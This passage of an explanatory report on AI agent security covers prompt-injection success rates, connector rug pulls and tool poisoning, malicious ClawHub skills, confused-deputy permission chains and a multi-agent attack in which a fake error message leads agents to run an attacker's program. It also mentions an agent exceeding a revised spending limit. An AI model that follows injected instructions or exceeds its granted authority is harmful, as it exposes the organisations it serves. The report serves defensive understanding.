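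Gray Swan, the security firm that runs these competitions, has turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the results for 1,804 attacks. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

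A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can try something new. Anthropic therefore also published results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards. Of these attempts, 56.87% succeeded, and the attacker broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target.

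All the successful attacks in that test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. This happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. A company that picks a model for its resistance to injection may therefore be relying on a different model for some requests. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions cut the attack success rate to 12.80%, though attacks still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

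Models with openly available weights, which a company can run on its own machines, did worse in *IterInject* (2026), which tested an attacker that revises its text after each failure. Out of 248 cases per model, the attacker succeeded in 86 against GLM-5.1, 150 against MiniMax-M2.7, 162 against Qwen3.5-27B and 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, the first success came at about the third version of the text.

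Where an agent finds the text also affects the outcome. In *LivePI* (2026), injections by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while injections through a group chat worked against every model tested. The paper attributes this at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages. The wholesaler's assistant can only post to the supplier channel. If the company also let it read the replies, attackers might have an easier way in than the mailbox.

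*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, comes closer to an overall average. Attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and in 15.4% as measured by a set of fixed checks. The models tested ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, so the rate for any particular product could be far from this average.

### Small risks over many exposures

Suppose that each hostile email has a 1% chance of success. This is close to the 1.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent with its safeguards on. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

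P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

which for 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With a 0.1% chance per email, it would be about 26%. A success rate that looks excellent in a test can therefore still lead to a breach, and one breach may be enough to lose the whole customer list.

Published results for repeated attacks show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

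| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably because successes cluster in certain situations. When Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Claude Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one success.

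The 95% figure for the wholesaler may therefore be much too high or much too low. In an extreme case, 1% of companies might have a setup that always fails and the rest a setup that never does. Sending 300 hostile emails to one randomly chosen company would then have a 1% chance of success, the same as sending one. An attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised would be no worse off, because sending one email to each of 1,000 companies would produce ten successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

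Attackers can also make later attempts more likely to succeed by revising their text, as *IterInject* does, or by reusing attacks that worked elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. But a company that notices an early attempt can block the sender or switch the assistant off.

The 300 exposures in the calculation are all hostile emails, which may be a tiny share of what the assistant reads. How long a company takes to receive that many depends on how often criminals use the technique, and the benchmarks cannot measure this because their designers supply every attack. Criminals have at least begun using it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents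 into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. The websites Zscaler found were designed to get money rather than data, so an agent that can make payments may be worth attacking even if it has no access to secrets.

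## How connectors change and pass data onward

The provider of a connector writes the tool descriptions that the host puts into the model's context, and can change them after a customer has approved the connector. This gives the provider a more dependable way to reach the model than sending hostile email, which the agent may never read.

Suppose the wholesaler connected its assistant to Dropbox in mid-May 2026. A reviewer read the definitions of the connector's eight tools, saw that none was labelled "destructive", and approved it. By the end of June the connector had 24 tools, four of them labelled destructive. The host had fetched the server's current list of tools, without anyone at the wholesaler installing anything or changing a setting.

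If the maker of the accounting system adds a function for deleting ledger entries, the nightly integration never calls it, because its code doesn't include that call. The assistant, however, can call a new tool as soon as the definition enters its context. Both systems are exposed if a provider changes what an existing function does with the data it receives.

### How often connectors change

The Dropbox figures come from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, the firm tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live in Claude or ChatGPT, and 931 of them (37%) changed.

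| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds its own instructions to the context | No | Yes |

Between the first and last versions of Dropbox's connector, the share of tools that can create, change or delete something rose only slightly, from 38% to 42%. The number of possible sequences of tool calls grew much faster. An agent with no other tools could have made 4,680 different sequences of up to four calls with the first version and 346,200 with the last.

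Across all the connectors, providers added 1,686 tools, rewrote 1,127 descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. An input change alone can alter what data leaves the company. If a tool that took an email address now also takes a name and a phone number, the model may well fill them in from its context. Fifty connectors changed their endpoints, the addresses that receive the calls, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools that write.

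Most of these changes are probably ordinary product development, since people who use an assistant to find documents soon want it to file them too. The 21 connectors that went from read-only to write access are 0.8% of the total. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, and its figure of a change "every 9 minutes" makes the changes sound more evenly spread than they were. Datadog's connector alone had 310 change events, and Zscaler added 122 tools to its Claude connector in one day, which a customer could treat as a single update.

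During the study, 283 connectors began adding instructions to the model's context, mostly because ChatGPT had just introduced a field for them. Some of the 931 connectors that changed may have changed in no other way. The field can still create new routes for data. Aleph's connector uses it to tell agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong, incomplete or awkward to get. Aleph presumably wants to improve its product, but an agent's report of a failed search could include the customer data it was searching for.

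Studies of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, help to put the 37% in proportion. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Of the servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. This makes it a mistake to compound a daily rate. Bharti's median rate of 1.47% a day would predict

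1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

after a month, three times the measured share, because the same busy servers keep changing. The registry holds a short description of each server and leaves out its tools, so Bharti could not see most of the changes that PromptArmor counted. *MCPEvol-Bench* did look at tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that by the latest versions of the servers it studied, their developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

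Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 370 had moved their endpoint to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations. But an attacker who had taken over a server could make the same change, and neither the registry nor an installed client could distinguish it from a routine migration.

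An agent's maker can also expand what a connector can do. Until December 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot could only read from the outside services that its users connected. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that Copilot can now create, update and delete content in those services. Copilot requests approval for each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool.

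### A second AI service behind the connector

A connector's tool list shows what an agent can request, but may not show which service processes the request. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* covers all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and flags 386 of their 7,517 tools (5%) as highly likely to call another AI service. The flagged tools are spread across 189 connectors (39%). The largest groups of these tools generate content, search by meaning, or summarise documents and answer questions about them. PromptArmor does not report observing any traffic, so the calls are unconfirmed and the true number of connectors could be higher or lower.

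Zoom's connector is one of the 189. Suppose the wholesaler installs it in Claude, and a clerk who has been looking at Marsh Foods' account asks what the company promised the customer in last week's call. The request could travel like this:

1. The host sends the clerk's question and the rest of the context to Anthropic, which runs the model.
2. The model picks Zoom's meeting search and writes a query. It includes the customer's name, credit limit and overdue balance, because these are in the context and might help the search.
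3. The host sends the query to Zoom's server.
4. Zoom's AI service may pass the query to any of twelve subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle data for Zoom, and may use any of ten families of models to produce an answer.
5. The answer returns through Zoom's server, and the host adds it to the context.

The wholesaler can record the query, the time, the tool and the answer, but its record ends at Zoom. It would not show which subprocessor received the credit limit, in which country, or how long that company will keep it. Zoom's list of subprocessors would only narrow the recipient to twelve companies. Zoom could also later change the model behind the tool without changing the tool's definition.

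Conventional software providers also use subprocessors, and the wholesaler may not know who hosts its accounting system. But the nightly integration always sends the same fields, so the wholesaler can tell what data any recipient holds. To find out what data has gone to Zoom, it would have to read the assistant's queries.

Some connectors have far more hidden destinations. PromptArmor lists three tools for the Jentic connector: `search_apis`, `load_execution_info` and `execute`. With these, Claude can reach more than 10,000 APIs, the interfaces that let programs use other services. A reviewer could read all three tool definitions and still not know where data might go.

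An agent application can also make part of the record misleading by switching connectors partway through an action. AldiPower's *Security* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case in which a developer had enabled two connectors to the same server. ChatGPT began an action through one connector, then sent the follow-up call, including a one-time confirmation code from the first connector, through the other without telling the user. This is a single report, and both connectors led to the same server, but a log of the first connector would have omitted the follow-up call.

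Contracts may not fully make up for the missing record. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes an experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts containing fake secrets. Attackers later used secrets from prompts at three of the providers, in some cases even though Dragos had set a flag for zero data retention. Dragos could trace the secrets because it had planted a different set in each prompt. A company whose real data leaked from a subprocessor would have no such marker.

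### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

A hostile provider can also exploit this freedom to write and rewrite tool descriptions. *MCP-ITP* (2026) defines tool poisoning as putting malicious instructions in a tool's description, and credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first showing how serious it is for MCP. They published the attack at the security firm Invariant Labs in April 2025.

Suppose the wholesaler installs a free connector for estimating delivery costs. Its description explains the calculation, then tells the assistant to look up the recipient's customer record before sending any email and pass it to the estimator as "notes". A clerk who never asks for an estimate can still trigger the theft, because the description is in the context whenever the host loads the tool. However, *MCP-ITP* reports that injections designed for tool results succeed much less often when an attacker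 moves them into a description.

A careful reviewer might notice the odd sentence about customer records, so the provider can publish an honest description, wait for approval and then add the sentence. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several versions. The provider may swap the description, move the endpoint to an attacker's server, or put a backdoor in the code without changing the definition. An attacker can also make a series of small changes, none of which looks alarming. Someone who takes over an honest provider's server can do all of this too.

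DZone reports that in June 2026 Microsoft's security team described an attack that works because a tool's description changes after approval. The agent uses an approved server, and every call is within normal limits. No alert fires because each request looks like the ones before it.

These attacks appear to be rare in the official registry. Kraishan scanned source code for 14,353 servers and found no tool poisoning. But the scanner looked for known patterns, such as orders to hide an action from the user, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so the finding is weaker than the number of servers suggests. A server can also return a description that does not appear in its published code. The most common serious weakness Kraishan found was accepting network connections without proper authentication,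 which affected about 7% of the servers.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals have had more success with skills. A skill is a package that teaches an agent a task. It contains an instruction file named `SKILL.md` and often some scripts. ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated attack campaign on 1 February. Publishing a skill required only the instruction file and an account more than a week old. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings.

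*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used the old trick of requiring the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how the main campaign used false error messages to get users to paste in a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that takes browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Ordinary malware scanners have a fair chance of catching such a program, but they are less likely to recognise a small group of skills that attacked the agent itself. One of these rewrote the agent's prompt, adding goals such as collecting other prompts and spreading itself.

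Published counts of malicious skills vary widely. Koi's first audit found 341 among 2,857 skills (12%), and Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8%). By 5 February, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. *Technical Report* (2026) reports only 76 manually confirmed cases on ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by their behaviour. The higher shares describe one marketplace during an attack, and some counts include copies of the same skill under new names. None of these figures measures a particular company's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how the company chooses skills.

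### What the July 2026 specification requires

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP does not require a new approval whenever a tool changes, though its maintainers could add that requirement. The changelog lists no signatures for tool definitions, no version pinning and no renewed consent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the current draft of the standard's tools page, the set of tools "MAY change over time".

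Under the standard, a client can subscribe to changes in the tool list, and a server that has declared support for change notices should send one when the list changes. Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes* explains that under the July version, the client receives no notices unless it opens this subscription. If the connection drops, the server does not queue the notices the client missed, so the client has to fetch the list again, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers. These rules work well enough between honest parties, but a hostile provider can change its tools without sending a notice.

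Another new rule, meant to reduce traffic, requires every tool list to state how long a client may treat it as fresh. The provider chooses that period. The tools page also lets a server return different tools depending on the user's authorisation. It makes sense to hide an administrator's tools from a clerk, but this means a reviewer who logs in with one account may approve a list that other employees never see.

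Tool labels give little extra assurance. A provider can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and many applications use these labels to decide whether to ask for confirmation. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, the labels are hints, and an untrusted server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

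### Whether signing or pinning would help

A company can add its own check by pinning tool definitions. When it approves a connector, its software computes a hash of each definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The software recomputes the hashes whenever the tool list arrives and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until someone reviews it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* does this with each tool's description and input schema. Bharti recommends a similar trigger for security scanners, along with regular checks of the whole registry. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

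With signing, the provider attaches a cryptographic signature to the definition or program, and the client uses it to check that the definition or program came from that provider. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, proposes both signing and pinning for MCP tools.

| Change | Signature | Pinned definition |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor without the provider's key substitutes a tool | Detects it | Detects it if the definition differs |
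| The provider rewrites a description | Accepts it | Detects it |
| The provider moves the endpoint | Accepts it | Detects it only if the pin covers the address |
| The provider changes the code on its own server | Accepts it | Misses it |
| The provider starts using another AI service | Accepts it | Misses it |

Pinning a tool, which means recording its approved state so that later changes can be detected, has to cover everything the model reads. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by jkelly-dev1, tested eight kinds of change, and pinning only what the approval dialog showed caught one of them. Pinning a version number is even weaker. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls on 16 servers over 77 days, and the behaviour of seven tools drifted while every server's recorded version stayed the same.

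Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested a tool that was malicious from the start. It carries a valid signature and correctly reads text from scanned pages, but it also keeps documents from earlier calls and adds them to its next request to an approved service. In the researchers' example, the assistant gives the tool a salary sheet and later an invoice, and the tool sends the salary sheet out with the invoice. The tool leaked data in all three trials with signature checks and a pinned publisher key. It also did so in all three trials with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which addresses a tool can contact, because the address was on the permitted list. The team stopped the leak by running each call in a fresh copy of the tool that held only the data its destination was allowed to see. The wholesaler can do this for programs on its own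 machines, but not for a server that Dropbox or Zoom runs.

Pinning would also require someone at the wholesaler to review updates regularly. Over six weeks, PromptArmor counted 3,477 new tools, rewritten descriptions and changed inputs, or about 1.4 per connector. At that rate, a company with 20 connectors would have to review about five changes a week. Popular connectors change more than average, though many of their changes arrive together. If the reviewer starts approving updates without reading them, a rewritten description will get through with the rest.

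## Whose permissions an agent uses

When a clerk asks a wholesaler's AI assistant to search email, the mail service receives only a request and a credential, and the credential determines what the service releases. The data an agent can reach therefore depends on whose credentials it uses at each step, and these may allow it to do far more than the clerk could.

### Access tokens and scopes

Many connectors obtain their credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. When a clerk connects her mailbox, the mail service shows her the permissions, called scopes, that the application requests. One scope might allow reading mail, and another sending it. If she agrees, the service issues an access token with those scopes, a string of characters that the application sends with each later request. Access tokens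 often expire within hours, but the application can use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones without asking the clerk again.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Their scopes also tend to be broad. Permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox, even if a clerk only asked about one customer's complaints, and it remains valid after she gets her answer. A provider may ask for more scopes later, as Dropbox did.

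An agent can instead use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The nightly integration's code uses its service account only to copy orders. An agent that serves the whole staff needs a service account with enough permissions to handle any employee's request, unless the company finds a way to pass each employee's permissions to the agent.

### The confused deputy

A program with broad authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets it to use the authority for them. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

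Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

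Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to indicate which of them it was relying on when it opened a file. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. A company can create the same fault in an agent by connecting a new tool, without changing the agent's code.

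The obvious fixes didn't work well. If the compiler refused to write to the system directory, it would also block users with a legitimate reason to write there. A list of protected files would need constant updating. Tymshare let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a particular file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for her output file instead of the file's name. She couldn't give it a capability for the billing file because she wouldn't have one.

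The compiler's mistake concerned one file name, whereas an agent chooses whole actions. The wholesaler's assistant was a confused deputy in the email attack, because the attacker had no access to customer records and used the assistant's. Another agent can exploit the same weakness. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as approved. In a variant they describe, an agent that lacks a permission starts a second agent that has it and gives that agent the task.

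### A chain that exceeds everyone's permissions

Suppose the wholesaler adds two specialised agents. The personnel agent has a service account that can read all 80 employees' personnel files, and the mail agent can send email. Ruth, a clerk, may send email but may read only her own file. She asks the mail agent to send her her manager's file. The mail agent passes the request to the personnel agent, which reads the file with its service account and returns the text. The mail agent then sends the text to Ruth.

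| | Read Ruth's file | Read the other 79 files | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personnel agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail agent | No | No | Yes |
| Chain, each agent using its own credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain limited by Ruth's permissions | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three agents can email the manager's file alone, but together they can, because each checks only whether its own credentials allow its step.

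A safer rule limits each step to the intersection of two sets of permissions. Call the actions that Ruth may take *U*, and the actions that agent *i*'s credentials allow *Aᵢ*. Agent *i* may then take only the actions in

U ∩ Aᵢ

With this intersection of permissions, the personnel agent can read only Ruth's own file, and the mail agent can only send email. The company has to work out the intersection separately for each step. If it intersected the full permissions of Ruth and both agents, no permissions would remain, because the mail agent can't read files and the personnel agent can't send email. The mail agent can pass on Ruth's right to read her file without having that right itself.

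Developers have practical reasons to let each agent use its own credentials instead of the user's. One service account works for every employee, and a scheduled task may have no user present whose permissions could limit it. Passing a user's permissions along also requires support from every system in the chain.

The rule can be too strict. If Ruth asks how her pay compares with the average for clerks, the answer depends on files she isn't allowed to read, although the wholesaler may be happy to tell her the average. The wholesaler could offer a tool that returns only that figure. Similarly, Tymshare's compiler had to update a statistics file each time a user ran it, even though ordinary users couldn't write to that file.

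The rule also leaves some thefts possible. If an attacker's email gets the agents to send Ruth's own file to a stranger, her permissions allow every step. If the head of personnel, who is allowed to read all 80 files, makes a request that goes wrong, the rule protects none of them.

### What a receiving service can verify

When the personnel agent requests a file, the personnel database must check whether to release it. If the request carries the agent's service-account token, the database can verify that it came from software with the agent's credentials. The request might also state that the agent is acting for Ruth, but the model generated that text, possibly by copying it from an attacker's email. If the agent uses Ruth's token instead, the database can verify that she authorised some access, but may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from hers. Reid and colleagues recommend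 giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner, and advise against using shared credentials or the user's own.

Token exchange, an extension to OAuth that the IETF published in 2020, allows one token to identify both Ruth and the agent. If she asks the mail agent for a copy of her own file, the exchange could go as follows:

1. Ruth signs in, and the company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the mail agent a token that identifies her.
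2. The mail agent exchanges this for a token that only the personnel agent will accept, with permission to read Ruth's file and nothing else. It sends the new token along with her request.
3. The personnel agent presents that token and its own credentials to the authorisation server, and asks for access to the personnel database.
4. If company policy allows this, the server issues a token that names Ruth as the subject and the personnel agent as the actor. The token works only at the database and expires within minutes.
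5. The database checks the server's signature and releases Ruth's file. It would refuse a request for her manager's.

Each exchange can narrow Ruth's permissions further, and the company can require that no exchange add permissions. No later agent could then have more of Ruth's authority than an earlier one. Under the standard, the server decides which exchanges to permit, so a badly configured server could still issue a token that is too broad. A token may also list earlier actors in the chain, but the standard bars services from basing access decisions on them.

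A correct token proves only that the server approved a type of access for Ruth, not that she wanted this particular action. An agent following an injected instruction can use the same access.

Permissions can also change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again before the purchase would have prevented this. If a company stops an agent that has started others, the others may keep running unless the shutdown also covers them or they have a time limit.

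### Identity standards for agents

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* questions how well existing identity standards suit agents. Companies use OAuth 2.0 to grant access, and SAML and OpenID Connect to let people sign in to one system with an identity from another. According to the brief, these standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, human or machine. A chain such as Ruth's involves several parties, and the permissions it needs depend on the route it takes. The forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but says this would be awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

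Reid and colleagues are more optimistic about agents within one organisation, where they think mature standards can already link each agent to an accountable person. The wholesaler can run a single authorisation server and require all its own agents to use it, but it can't require this of agents from outside the company.

Several standards address agents that belong to strangers. Web Bot Auth, which the IETF began drafting in 2025, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can check whose key it used. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let an issuer sign statements about an agent, such as who owns it, for others to check. Reid and colleagues consider these last two mature standards, but say that agents still lack a widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw, because the issuer can't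 notify everyone who might check them. Current systems therefore rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for long-running agents.

Payment companies have made more progress in showing when an agent acts for someone. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. These businesses already had contracts and a shared network, which agents usually lack when their owners don't know each other. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

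### When an attacker steals the tokens

An attacker who exploits a confused deputy gets the agent to use its token but never obtains the token. Stealing the token lets an attacker use it without the agent. In two breaches at companies that sell AI products, attackers used stolen tokens to access other companies' systems.

The first involved Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to turn conversations into sales leads, and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, The Record reported. The attacker also got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens for customers' connections.

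*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might open further systems. The attacker also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen tokens covered hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

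The limits on the tokens contained some of the damage. In Google Workspace, the attacker could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. CyberScoop later reported that Salesloft had not explained why it stored customers' tokens in the cloud environment.

According to Trend Micro, the second breach began in about February 2026 with password-stealing malware at Context.ai, which makes AI office tools. Context.ai's *Security Update* states that an intruder probably took tokens from users of its consumer product and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account. A reviewer who checked only Vercel's suppliers could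 therefore have missed the connection.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive, which may have given access to more systems. Vercel initially identified a limited subset of affected customers, later found a few more accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October.

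Neither Google's advisory nor Vercel's bulletin describes any decision by an AI agent. In the Drift case, the attacker queried Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, and the chatbot did not choose what to read. An ordinary web form could have led to the same theft if its provider had stored the same tokens. These breaches are therefore poor evidence that agents choose dangerous routes, but they show the danger of leaving many customers' tokens with one provider. Agent products add to this danger because they are most useful when they have access to many services.

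Token theft and confused deputy attacks also call for different defences. Revoking a stolen token stops the thief from using it, though the thief keeps any data already copied. In a confused deputy attack, the token is still held by the agent it was issued to, so revoking it would also stop the agent's legitimate work.

### Three tiers of governance

The wholesaler can revoke its own agents' tokens, but it has less control once other organisations' agents are involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that interacting agents share.

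| Tier | Example at the wholesaler | Controls it has | Controls it has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The mail agent asks the personnel agent for a file | Every agent's permissions, identity, logs, testing and shutdown | None |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | The assistant places orders with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement | Its own agents, plus whatever the agreement provides, such as shared identities and message formats | Setting the supplier's permissions, inspecting its agent, seeing all the logs, testing the whole system alone, and reversing a completed deal alone |
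| Open environments: no common authority | An unknown buyer's agent emails the company | Its own agents and the requests it lets them accept | Agreed rules, guaranteed identities, a shared way to settle disputes, and anyone able to order the other agent to stop |

In the first tier, the company's authorisation server can look up the permissions of both Ruth and the personnel agent, so it can work out which ones they share. The company may still fail to use this control, or its agents may act faster than its staff can review what they do.

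In the second tier, the supplier knows what its own agent may do but must rely on the wholesaler to say what Ruth may order. A signed token can prove that the wholesaler made the statement, but the two companies may interpret it differently. One may take "authorised" to mean that Ruth can ask for a price, and the other that she can commit the company to buy. Their agreement can define such terms, require both agents to confirm a deal before it becomes binding, and allow a period for cancellation. These measures do not let the wholesaler retrieve customer data that its assistant has sent to the supplier, although the agreement may require the supplier to delete it.

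In an open environment, the wholesaler may not know who is behind an agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. It therefore can't tell what the requester is allowed to do, and the safest choice is to allow only what it would allow any stranger. Reid and colleagues suggest either restricting an agent to narrow tasks, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue, or joining voluntary identity and reputation systems. They describe most of the infrastructure for these systems as immature. Some of the failures they discuss for this tier, such as agents taking control of shared infrastructure, are theoretical, and nobody has yet observed them at scale.

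Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers starts interacting with an outside agent as soon as one of those people uses one. The wholesaler may consider its assistant an internal tool and set its permissions accordingly, but anyone's agent can write to the mailbox the assistant reads.

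## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

Suppose the wholesaler tries to protect its data by dividing the assistant's work among three agents, so that none of them has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The reading agent opens emails, attachments and web pages, but it has no access to customer records and can't send anything out. The operations agent can search customer records, send email and run programs on a company server, but it never opens anything from outside. The coordinating agent takes requests from staff and passes tasks and results between the other two. The team as a whole still has the full trifecta, because messages between the agents can carry an attacker's instructions.

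### One document, three agents

Suppose a stranger emails the company a price list, and a clerk asks the team to summarise it.

1. The coordinating agent asks the reading agent to open the price list.
2. The reading agent opens it and finds what looks like an error message instead of prices. According to the message, the file is protected and will open only if someone runs it as a program.
3. The reading agent reports the error, including the supposed remedy.
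4. The coordinating agent now has an obstacle to get past, so it asks the operations agent to run the file.
5. The operations agent runs it, which starts the attacker's program on the company's server.

The reading agent only reported what it found, and the operations agent never saw the document. At each handoff, the harness put one agent's output into the next agent's context, where the model treated it as a task or an update on one. The handoffs did not preserve the text's origin. When the reading agent opened the file, its harness could at least mark the text as outside content, but once the agent had restated that text, the coordinating agent received it as a report from another agent.

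A coordinating agent has good reason to act on the reports it receives from other agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which helps determine which agent works next. A coordinator that ignored error messages couldn't recover from ordinary failures, so an attacker who imitates one exploits a feature the team needs. The paper describes this as laundering the attacker's request and classes the agents as confused deputies.

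### Tests on three agent frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested such attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. The researchers ran each variant ten times and counted a run as a success if the agent team tried to execute a program that would have given an attacker remote control of the computer.

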